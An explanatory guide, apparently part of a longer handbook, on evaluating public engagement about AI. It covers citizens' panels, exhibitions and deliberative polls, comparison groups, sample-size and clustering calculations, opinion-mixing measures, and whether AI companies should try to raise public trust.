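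Turning the criteria into measurements takes work. *Analysis of a normative framework* (Rowe et al., 2008) describes how evaluators did this for *GM Nation?*, the UK's 2003 public debate on whether to allow commercial growing of genetically modified crops. The evaluators developed instruments to measure the criteria, then examined whether the criteria were valid and how good the instruments were. Rowe et al. also remark that there was little empirical evidence for the claimed benefits of engagement.

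*Difficulties in evaluating public engagement* (Rowe et al., 2005) separates the problem of deciding how to evaluate from the practical problem of doing it. For example, no questionnaire can settle whether a panel has succeeded if it gives poor advice and a minister follows it. Getting 40 tired people to fill in a form before their train leaves is a practical problem, which the organiser can solve by putting the form on the agenda.

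### The OECD's guidance

In its guidelines, the OECD recommends reserving time in the programme for surveys, because fewer people reply once they have gone home. It also recommends commissioning the evaluators while the process is still being designed, and agreeing dates for going back to members afterwards. By then, members can say whether the authority responded constructively to their recommendations, and evaluators can ask officials about their progress in carrying them out.

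The OECD recommends an independent evaluation for processes that last about four days or more. The evaluator can work inside the commissioning body but must have no conflict of interest over the policy, must not help design or run the process, and must be functionally independent of the people who do. Government can still fund the evaluation. In Ireland, the prime minister's department paid for research evaluating the Citizens' Assembly, while the Irish Research Council ran the award.

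For a local process of one to three days, the organisers' own reflections may have to serve as the evaluation. The guidelines include questionnaires for members and organisers, so even a small council doesn't have to write its own. Standard questions also make it possible to compare panels.

Members know whether they felt rushed or ignored, but most have no other panel to compare theirs with, so their opinions need careful interpretation. This is why the OECD wants independent evaluators to consider members' answers alongside the evaluators' own observations and a review of the briefing materials.

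Members can also help decide what to evaluate. Healthy Democracy, an American organisation that runs citizens' panels, has begun setting up small committees of members to do this. These committees have introduced daily feedback forms and written a long survey for their fellow members. Daily forms have an advantage over a final survey because a facilitator who learns on Thursday that two people aren't getting a chance to speak can try to fix the problem on Friday.

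The guidelines are weakest on effects. They cover how organisers set up and run a process, and the OECD leaves guidance on long-term impact to further research. In the repairs example, the guidelines would help a good deal with the first four rows of the chain but much less with the last two.

### The evaluation of the People's Panel on AI

The People's Panel on AI brought 11 members of the public to London for four days during the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Four days is the shortest length at which the OECD recommends an independent evaluation, and the panel had one. The evaluator used two rounds of surveys, observation, interviews and a review of documents, and reached favourable conclusions.

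This combination was sensible for such a small panel. Two rounds of surveys can show whether someone's answers changed, and an interview can show why. An observer may notice a facilitator cutting somebody off, which members might be too polite to mention. Documents record what the organiser intended before the week began.

In a group of only 11 people, "ten of the 11 agreed" is clearer than "91% agreed", and an evaluator can follow each person's answers instead of comparing averages.

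The evaluator said they did not have the time or resources to assess longer-term impact. The favourable findings therefore cover how the panel worked and what people thought of it at the time, but not whether it influenced AI policy.

A modest follow-up would have been feasible. Half-hour interviews with all 11 members and ten of the officials or company staff who heard the recommendations would have taken ten and a half hours, plus the time to arrange them and write them up. The evaluator could have asked the officials and staff what they remembered, without prompting them, and then whether they had used any of it. An organiser could include a follow-up like this in the original contract, with a date one year after the panel.

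Evaluations also matter to organisers commercially. *Public Voices in AI*, by Connected by Data, explains that the programme commissioned the organisation to run an advisory panel "following our success with the People's Panel on AI". Winning work this way is legitimate, but the prospect of it gives any organiser a reason to want a favourable evaluation, and an evaluator who hopes for later work from that organiser has a reason to write one. A funder can reduce the problem by choosing and paying the evaluator itself, and by asking the evaluator to declare past and expected work with the organiser.

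The later advisory panel used a method that others could copy. Its six members met regularly with the programme's researchers from July 2024. At the last meeting, in February 2025, they went through the programme's outputs and reviewed how their input had shaped the work. Going through a draft line by line with the people who commented on it takes few resources and is a way to check their influence, as long as someone also lists the comments that changed nothing.

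### Assessing your own work

A charity running two workshops is unlikely to hire an evaluator, but it could use the self-assessment workbook from Public Voices in AI, which is for organisations, practitioners and technologists who want to examine and improve how they involve the public. People Powered's *Resources for further reading* lists it as *A Framework and Self Assessment Workbook for Including Public Voices in AI* (2025), by Reema Patel. Members of the public advised on the workbook, according to Public Voices in AI's *How to build the AI-enabled society that different members of the public want*.

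RAi UK's *Public Voices in AI* describes an accompanying framework that covers different stages of AI development and ranges from "low power" to "high power". It draws on Arnstein's ladder and the IAP2 spectrum. The framework can help an organiser avoid the common mistake of promising a high-power exercise but planning a low-power one.

A weakness of self-assessment is that the team marks its own work. The team could ask a partner organisation and two participants to assess the same event separately, then discuss the answers that differ most. If the staff think participants had real influence and the participants don't, that disagreement is more useful than any of the scores. The team should also fill in its part both before and after the event, so that it can't quietly lower its ambitions to match what happened.

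### Observing and timing exhibition visitors

Museum visitors, unlike panel members, haven't agreed to an agenda, and most will leave without speaking to anyone. Evaluators therefore often begin by watching them.

In a timing and tracking study, an observer stands near the entrance with a floor plan and follows the next adult who crosses a chosen line. This rule stops the observer from picking people who look interested. The observer marks each stop, times it and notes what the visitor does, such as reading aloud or calling a friend over. A sign at the door should tell visitors that staff are observing.

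Suppose the museum tracks 50 visitors to its bus exhibit. Twenty stop at the seat, half of them for less than 40 seconds, and the text on the screen takes 90 seconds to read. Three in five visitors therefore don't stop, and at least half of those who do can't have read everything. The museum should shorten the text before spending money on a questionnaire about what people learned from it.

The time visitors spend at an exhibit is a poor measure of learning, as the DataBites pizza exhibit showed. Someone may stay for five minutes because the instructions are confusing. Observation works best alongside a question that visitors answer in their own words.

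A before-and-after questionnaire can show whether visitors' answers changed during the visit. It also interrupts the visit, and people may learn from the first form what to look for. An evaluator worried about this can instead question one set of visitors on the way in and a different set on the way out. The evaluator then can't tell which individuals changed, and the museum needs more respondents to detect the same effect.

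Delayed follow-up is the only one of these methods that can show whether any effect lasted, but many visitors drop out. If 600 visitors complete both forms, half leave an email address and a third of those reply a month later, the museum will have 100 replies. These will probably come from the keenest visitors, which the evaluator can check by comparing their original answers with those of the other 500.

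### A questionnaire for a short visit

Koeman, Romp and their colleagues at Leiden University faced most of these difficulties when they took an exhibit about quantum technology to Lowlands in August 2024. Lowlands is a three-day Dutch music festival with more than 60,000 visitors, and it is an unusually difficult place to get people to fill in forms. The exhibit had 13 panels, including two videos and several things to handle, and people typically stayed for about 20 minutes. Their evaluation method would suit a travelling exhibition about AI almost unchanged.

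Staff invited people in by chatting about quantum technology, taking care not to explain anything the exhibit covered. At the entrance, visitors signed a consent form, filled in a paper questionnaire and received a random code. They wrote the code on a second questionnaire as they left, so the researchers could compare each person's answers without knowing who the person was.

The first form had three questions about the visitor and 18 items answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Four of these items measured how much science featured in the person's life, such as whether they discussed it with friends. The other 14 covered interest, attitude, concern and confidence in their own understanding, and visitors answered these 14 again afterwards. Of 812 participants, between 729 and 795 gave usable answers both times, depending on the topic. Most participants at the Amsterdam Light Festival didn't complete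 both of its longer questionnaires. The settings differed in other ways, but a short form at the exit is the safer choice.

The four measures moved in different directions. Average confidence rose from 2.1 to 2.8, while interest fell from 3.9 to 3.5. Attitude hardly changed, from 3.4 to 3.5, and concern rose slightly, from 2.5 to 2.7. If Koeman and colleagues had asked only about understanding, they could have reported a success and missed the fall in interest.

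They suggest that interest fell because the subject lost its novelty or seemed harder than people had expected. Another possible explanation is the wording of one statement, "I want to know more about how quantum technologies work". A visitor who has just learned enough to satisfy their curiosity might reasonably agree with it less. Asking separately whether they would read an article on the subject wouldn't completely solve this, but an open question asking why would help.

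The researchers dropped one item because answers to it didn't fit well with answers to the other two questions about concern. It asked visitors whether they had no concerns "because the benefits are likely greater than the risks". This combined two opinions, since someone can think the benefits are greater and still be worried. Testing the form on 20 people beforehand might have revealed the problem.

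The study also measured how well people thought they understood superposition, and not whether they did. An exhibition about AI should include at least one question with answers that somebody can mark. For the bus exhibit, a form based on the festival questionnaire could look like this:

> Give each statement a number from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree).
>
> 1. I want to know more about how software analyses camera footage.
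> 2. This software would make bus journeys safer.
> 3. I am concerned about this software.
> 4. I could explain to a friend how it might make a mistake.
>
> 5. Why might the software wrongly report that a passenger is drunk?

The museum would use identical wording on both forms. The festival's second form began its questions with "After visiting the exhibit", which may have reminded people that the researchers were looking for a change. The museum can compare what people know, from question 5, with the confidence they report in question 4 to see whether the exhibit made them more confident without teaching them much.

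Koeman and colleagues registered their plan publicly before the festival and published their questionnaires and anonymous data. This makes it harder to search the results for something flattering and present it as the original aim. They acknowledge that they didn't record how long each person stayed and didn't contact anyone later. An organiser could easily do both, the first by writing the time on each form.

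The participants were not typical of the Dutch population. About 77% had a degree, compared with 36% of Dutch people aged 15 to 75, and some had probably been drinking, although staff excluded anyone visibly intoxicated. Their answers to questions about science in their lives give some indication of how the choice of audience might affect the results. Visitors already more involved in science tended to change slightly less favourably in attitude, interest and confidence, so the results for a less scientific crowd might differ.

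### Judging speculative design

Speculative design has no generally accepted criteria comparable to Rowe and Frewer's, and its practitioners disagree about what it is for. Dunne and Raby want a design to make people question the present. The researchers who used AI-generated pictures at a Japanese science museum cared whether the process preserved participants' own ideas. A design could easily meet the first standard but not the second.

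Two of the studies already described used checks that other organisers can reuse. The Japanese researchers followed each concern from one picture to the next, which requires only a written list. Basoah and colleagues asked participants to comment on the researchers' interpretation of the stories, which helps prevent designers from reading in the message they hoped for. Neither check measures how thought-provoking an object is, and it would be unwise to invent a score for that. For example, a count of how many people looked surprised would mostly favour strange objects.

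### Matching measures to formats

Roundtables need a different test from panels because the guests already know the subject and have positions on it. ECNL's *Meaningful involvement of civil society in the AI lifecycle* sets three conditions: a purpose beyond the developer's interests, a fair process that starts early enough to affect decisions, and a visible impact. Visible impact is the easiest to check because it requires that participants receive feedback and that their contributions clearly shape the outcome.

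The table gives a starting point for each format. A small organisation should choose one early measure and one late one, and do both properly.

| Format | Outcome | Measure | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundtable | Guests' advice shapes a decision | Written feedback to guests; text compared before and after | One to three months for feedback; a year for the decision |
| Citizens' panel | Members understand the issue and can speak freely | Factual questions, observation and a confidential survey | First and last day |
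| Citizens' panel | The decision-holder acts on the advice | Replies, draft and final documents, interviews with officials and members | One month and one year |
| Deliberative poll | Opinions change after discussion | The same questions before and after, including to a comparison group | Before the event and within a week of it |
| Futures workshop | Somebody carries out the plan | A call to each person named in the record | On the agreed deadline, then after a year |
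| Speculative design | People's concerns survive the design process | A list of concerns checked against each version; participants' comments on the interpretation | After each version and before publication |
| Exhibition | Visitors notice the exhibit and understand it | Timing and tracking; linked questionnaires with an open question | First week |
| Exhibition | The visit has a lasting effect | The same questions by email | One month or more after the visit |

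## Judging whether a claimed effect is real

An organiser can use good measures and still claim too much. "The event increased trust in AI" combines several claims: that people trusted AI more afterwards, that the event was the reason, and usually that other people would react the same way. A form that visitors fill in once, on their way out, can't establish any of them.

### The MUSAE survey in Belgrade

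From 21 to 23 June 2025, the Palace of Science in Belgrade showed 11 food technology prototypes. Artists and small companies had built them for MUSAE, a European project in which teams start from an imagined future and make something people in it would need. *How Do Technological Prototypes in the Food Industry Impact People's Perception?* (Semeraro, Bečanović and colleagues, 2025) reports what visitors thought. A researcher stood next to a QR code and asked visitors who came by to scan it and fill in a survey. Over the three days, 24 people completed it.

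Visitors were surveyed only after the exhibition, when they rated their agreement on a five-point scale with statements such as "My trust in artificial intelligence (AI) has increased after the exhibition." They therefore had to remember how much they had trusted AI before they arrived. All four statements about trust described an increase, so a visitor whose trust had fallen and one whose trust hadn't changed could both only disagree. People also tend to agree with statements in surveys, perhaps more so when the researcher is standing nearby.

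The median answer was on the agreeing side for all four topics: health, trust, eating habits and the environment. Semeraro and colleagues conclude that the exhibition raised visitors' awareness and made them trust the technologies more. They also say it led visitors to change their eating habits, although the statements were only about whether visitors were considering a change.

The data do support the smaller claim that at least half of the 24 people who chose to answer leaned towards saying they trusted the technologies more. But the score behind this claim averages answers about AI, robots, wearable devices and new technology in general. Respondents were more doubtful about AI than about robots, so "The exhibition increased trust in AI" would be a poor summary even of what these visitors said.

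The written comments are more useful, because a design team can act on a criticism even if only one person makes it. Of the 21 people who left comments, about three questioned whether the prototypes would work or found them overambitious or unclear.

### Comparing two groups' changes

Asking people the same questions before and after an event, as the Amsterdam Light Festival study did, shows whether their answers changed but not why. Suppose a library has 100 places for an evening event about AI, and 200 people sign up. The library draws lots for the places and asks all 200 people to rate their trust in AI from 0 to 10, a week before the event and a week after it.

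| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended | 4.0 | 5.0 | +1.0 |
| Signed up but didn't get a place | 4.1 | 4.7 | +0.6 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +0.4 |

People who stayed at home also became more trusting, perhaps because the news that fortnight was full of stories about an AI system that had helped cancer patients. The library can therefore credit its event with only 0.4 points, not the full point. This assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the event, which the lottery makes likely. People who never signed up would be a worse comparison, because they may care less about AI and follow different news.

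Arnesen's *Enhancing public sector AI* describes a Norwegian deliberative poll on AI in public services. The organisers recruited 207 people through the national population registry and divided them into two groups, one to discuss AI and the other to discuss carbon capture and storage. Both groups received briefing materials, talked in small groups online and questioned experts, so enjoyment of the day or gratitude to the organisers can't easily explain a difference between them.

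The study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives average support for three uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The last column shows the difference between the two groups' changes.

| Use of AI | Discussed AI (118 people) | Discussed carbon capture (89 people) | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding where refugees settle | 4.28 → 5.22 | 4.19 → 4.26 | 0.88 |
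| Choosing whom to invite to a meeting about returning from sick leave | 4.32 → 5.17 | 4.00 → 4.06 | 0.80 |
| Deciding who gets parole | 3.58 → 4.49 | 3.49 → 3.42 | 0.97 |

Support hardly changed in the comparison group, so the day's discussion of AI very probably raised it among participants. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, link the rise to participants' greater knowledge, but the design can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of the tone of the briefing or the experts, because the same people received all of it. How far the result applies to other Norwegians is also uncertain, because about 61% of participants had a higher education, compared with 37% of the 24,001 people the organisers drew from the registry.

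Before-and-after figures can be misleading, as Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots shows. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that Brazilian participants' support for letting chatbots use people's emotional cues, if users know about it, rose by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. Support rose by just as much among Brazilians who filled in the two surveys without joining the discussion, so the discussion seems to have added nothing.

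Chang and colleagues made this comparison for 36 proposals in each of four countries, and 30 of the 144 differences were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about seven at the usual 5% threshold. The forum therefore changed some opinions, but any single significant difference may be due to chance.

The table leaves out the forum's best-known result, the rise in the share of people who thought AI had a positive impact. Chang and colleagues don't report how the comparison group's answers to that question changed. Some of the rise may also have come from people trying AI for themselves. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar went from 59.5% to 71.3% between the surveys.

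Even a randomly chosen comparison group can stop being comparable when people drop out. Only 39% of those invited to the forum took part and answered the second survey, while 74% of the comparison group answered it. The people who spent a weekend discussing chatbots were probably more interested in the subject. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the two groups' answers to the first survey, as Chang and colleagues did. They found few differences in three countries, but in Germany the groups differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals.

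Organisers also need the comparison group later if they want to claim a lasting effect. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues went back to the participants and comparison group of an American deliberative poll about a year after the event. The poll was about national politics, but evaluators of events about AI could follow the same plan.

### How many people are enough?

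The library's difference of 0.4 points might still be luck. The number of people the library needs to detect an effect depends on the effect's size compared with how much people's answers normally vary. Statisticians divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of that variation, and call the result d. If trust ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a rise of 0.5 points gives a d of 0.2.

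For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is about:

> 16 / d²

Under this rule, a study has a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there isn't one, and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d. The 16 is rounded up from about 15.7, which gives roughly 390 people in each group for a d of 0.2 and 63 for a d of 0.5. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

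The library's effect of 0.4 points is a d of only 0.16, so the library would need more than 600 people in each group to detect it reliably, and it has 100. Adjusting for each person's first answer would reduce the number needed, because it removes some of the ordinary variation. If the first and second answers correlate at 0.6, the library would need about a third fewer people, which is still far more than it has.

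A small study that finds no significant effect hasn't shown that the event failed. If it does find one, its estimate of the size is probably too high, because with so few people only an unusually large difference can be significant. Even if the Belgrade researchers had split their 24 respondents into two equal groups, they could have reliably detected only an effect larger than one standard deviation.

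### People who talk to each other

The rule also assumes that each person's answer is independent of everyone else's, which is unlikely after an hour's discussion. If one persuasive nurse describes how an AI system missed a patient's infection, the nine other people at her table may all become more worried. Their ten answers then contain less information than ten answers from people who had not talked to each other.

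To correct for this, the evaluator divides the number of participants by:

> 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of people in each group, and r is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between groups. With groups of ten and an r of 0.05, the result is 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45. Five hundred participants then provide about as much information as 345 independent people. If everyone in each group ended up with the same opinion, r would be 1 and the 500 participants would count as only 50.

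There is some evidence that members of a group change their views together. *Beyond Polarization* analyses a 2021 event in which 617 people at American colleges and universities discussed political and economic reforms in 116 small groups. When the statements made in a group were more supportive of a proposal, its members moved further towards that proposal, even if they hadn't said anything about it themselves. The event had no comparison group, so the briefing could have influenced both what people said and how they voted, but either way their answers weren't independent.

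These corrections can make a respectable sample effectively rather small. With groups of ten and an r of 0.05, the 202 national participants in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's October 2025 poll were enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.29 standard deviations or more from the comparison group's final answers. The 52 participants in Colorado were enough to detect only differences of about 0.58 or more. The Norwegian effects were between about 0.55 and 0.75, large enough to show up in a modest sample.

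A citizens' panel is harder to correct for, because its 40 members all hear the same speakers and talk to one another for days, so for this purpose they count as only one group. The evaluator would learn much more from a second panel with different speakers than from adding 20 members to the first.

### Opinion mixing

An average hides who moved. Everybody in a room may drift two points in the same direction, or supporters and opponents may change places while the average stays where it was. *Beyond Polarization* calls this second kind of change opinion mixing. It measures mixing with Kendall's τ (the Greek letter tau), which compares people two at a time:

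> τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

A pair agrees if the person who was more favourable before the event is still the more favourable one afterwards. Five people make ten pairs. In this invented example, they rate a proposal from 0 to 10:

| Person | Before | After, if everyone moves up two | After, if B and C swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 3 |
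| D | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| E | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| τ | | 1 | 0.8 |

A lower τ means more mixing in the order. When everyone moves up two points, all ten pairs stay in the same order and τ is 1, even though the average has also risen two points. When B and C swap, nine pairs keep their order and one doesn't, so τ is (9 − 1) / 10, or 0.8, while the average stays the same.

*Beyond Polarization* applies this to two of Meta's forums. The 2022 forum, on bullying and safety in virtual worlds, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. The 2023 forum, on chatbots, had 1,529 participants who completed both surveys. Both forums had comparison groups that only answered the surveys.

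| Forum | Median τ, participants | Median τ, survey only | Questions on which participants mixed more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.248 | 0.296 | 69 of 71 |
| 2023 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 41 of 44 |

The pattern is consistent, but the effect is small. A τ of 0.385 means that about 69% of pairs stayed in the same order, and a τ of 0.327 means about 66%. In both forums, discussion reordered only two or three more pairs per hundred than answering a survey twice did. Most of the reordering happened without deliberation, probably because many people don't have a settled opinion on how a chatbot should behave and pick a slightly different number each time.

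More mixing also isn't necessarily better, because τ would fall too if participants were tired by the end of the weekend and answered carelessly. The analysis leaves out anyone who had no opinion in at least one of the two surveys, so it misses people who formed their first view during the event.

The comparison groups also cast doubt on the popular claim that deliberation brings people together. In 2022, the spread of opinion among people who only answered the surveys narrowed on 69 of the 71 questions. Among participants, it narrowed on 43 and widened on 28. An organiser who looked only at participants could accurately report that their opinions moved closer together on most questions, but would miss that this happened on more questions among people who didn't take part.

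### Is a changed opinion a success?

Chang and colleagues point out that an opinion that stays the same after two days of counterarguments is as much a considered judgement as one that changes. This seems right, because someone who arrives opposed to AI in parole decisions, hears the case for it and remains opposed has still learned what the other side thinks. An evaluation that counts only changes of opinion would record that person as a failure.

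The size of a shift in opinion is also weak evidence of its cause. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants reflected on an issue with an AI's help before a group discussion. Their opinions moved by an average of 0.73 points from start to finish, compared with 0.76 and 0.79 in the two other groups. The AI's help seems to have made some of the change happen earlier without increasing the total. The paper acknowledges that a shift after reflection could come from careful thought or steering by the AI, and takes the similar totals as a sign that the AI wasn't steering people.

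A change in opinion is easier to defend if people were persuaded by good reasons. *Beyond Polarization* found that the link between what people said in a room and how opinions in that room changed was stronger when speakers justified their positions. New ideas made no detectable difference to that link. However, the scoring counted examples and anecdotes as justification, so a vivid but unusual story could score as well as solid evidence.

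Some researchers treat the change in a deliberative poll as a model of healthy influence. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares shifts in users' views after talking to language models with the shifts in four American polls, including Meta's 2023 forum. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* argues that a model trained to leave people's views alone might stop them from changing their minds when they want to. That is a fair objection to using "no change" as the target. But if a company helped to organise the poll, any slant in the poll's briefing becomes part of the standard for judging AI systems, possibly including the company's own.

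### Should an AI company try to raise trust?

Meta has reason to want people to like AI. In July 2026, *‘Call us whatever the hell you want’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that the company had launched a campaign to promote optimism about AI during a public backlash. Two years earlier, Meta had announced the results of the chatbot forum in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024). The first finding it listed was that most participants thought AI had had a positive impact and that deliberation had increased this view.

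MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* suggested that advertisers and AI companies could benefit from advertising campaigns that teach consumers about the technology. In Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, Alice Siu of the Deliberative Democracy Lab said the shift "underscores the value of informed discussion in shaping public opinion". She treats a more favourable view as a success, as does the science centres' report on Demystifying AI.

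The organisers have a reasonable defence. Participants spent most of the forum on specific proposals, and the question about AI's impact was one of many. The share who agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data also rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States, a result the organisers would be unlikely to seek if they only wanted to sell AI.

People can also have good reason to become more trusting. Nesta found in its deliberative research that people adjust their level of concern when they learn what public bodies have done about the risks of AI. It warns managers that people will probably see through empty reassurance.

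Higher trust is a poor goal for an AI company's event, because a company can raise trust without deserving it. A better goal is for people to trust reliable systems more than unreliable ones. Suppose a company shows 100 people two chatbots that give medical advice. One is right 95% of the time and the other 60%, and 50 people trust each one beforehand. If 80 people trust the first and 20 trust the second afterwards, average trust hasn't changed, but people have become better at judging which chatbot to trust. If 80 people trust each one afterwards, average trust has gone up, but the company has misled people about the second chatbot.

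A company that wants to show it meant to inform people can register in advance what it will measure, as the Leiden researchers did for their festival exhibit, and promise to release the results even if trust falls.

### What interviews and documents can show

A survey can show that a participant's trust rose from 4 to 6, but an interviewer can find out why. She may now think AI gives better answers, think the company is more honest, or just have liked the engineer at her table. These reasons would mean different things to a regulator. The interviewer should also talk to people whose answers didn't change, who may have reasons the organiser may not want to hear.

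Recordings of the discussions can show conditions on people's support that the percentages leave out. After Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's 2025 forum on wearables, only 16% of American participants supported AI glasses that start recording automatically. But in the discussions, participants were open to glasses that turned on automatically in an emergency or helped disabled people interpret their surroundings. A company that looked only at the 16% figure might drop a feature that some people need.

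General and practical questions can also get different answers. The share of participants in that forum who saw AI as a positive influence on their lives rose by nine points, but the average belief that AI glasses would help them do what they need to do at work didn't change. An interviewer could ask people what they had in mind when they answered the general question.

People interviewed about an event often don't know why they changed their minds, and may credit the organiser out of politeness. It helps to ask what has recently affected their view of AI before mentioning the event. If a participant talks about her son losing his job and never brings up the event, a higher score on the second survey probably shouldn't be attributed to it.

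Claims about decisions need evidence from documents and from the people who made the decisions. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* says the results helped shape some of the company's "most foundational choices to date" in designing its generative AI products. A survey of participants can't test this claim, because they weren't present when Meta made those choices.

An outsider checking whether the forum influenced Meta could start with a proposal that gained support. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, the forum increased support for chatbots that use past conversations, provided that users know about it and can see and delete their chat history. If Meta's chatbot began letting people delete their history after October 2023, the timing would be consistent with the forum having had an influence. But European privacy law already gave people a right to have their personal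 data deleted in many circumstances, so Meta might have added the feature anyway.

A September 2023 design plan without the feature, followed by a November memo citing the forum's results as the reason for adding it, would be much stronger evidence. So would an engineer's recollection of arguing against the feature and losing because of the forum. Meta could publish the two documents with the commercially sensitive parts removed, so readers could judge the claim without trusting the company.
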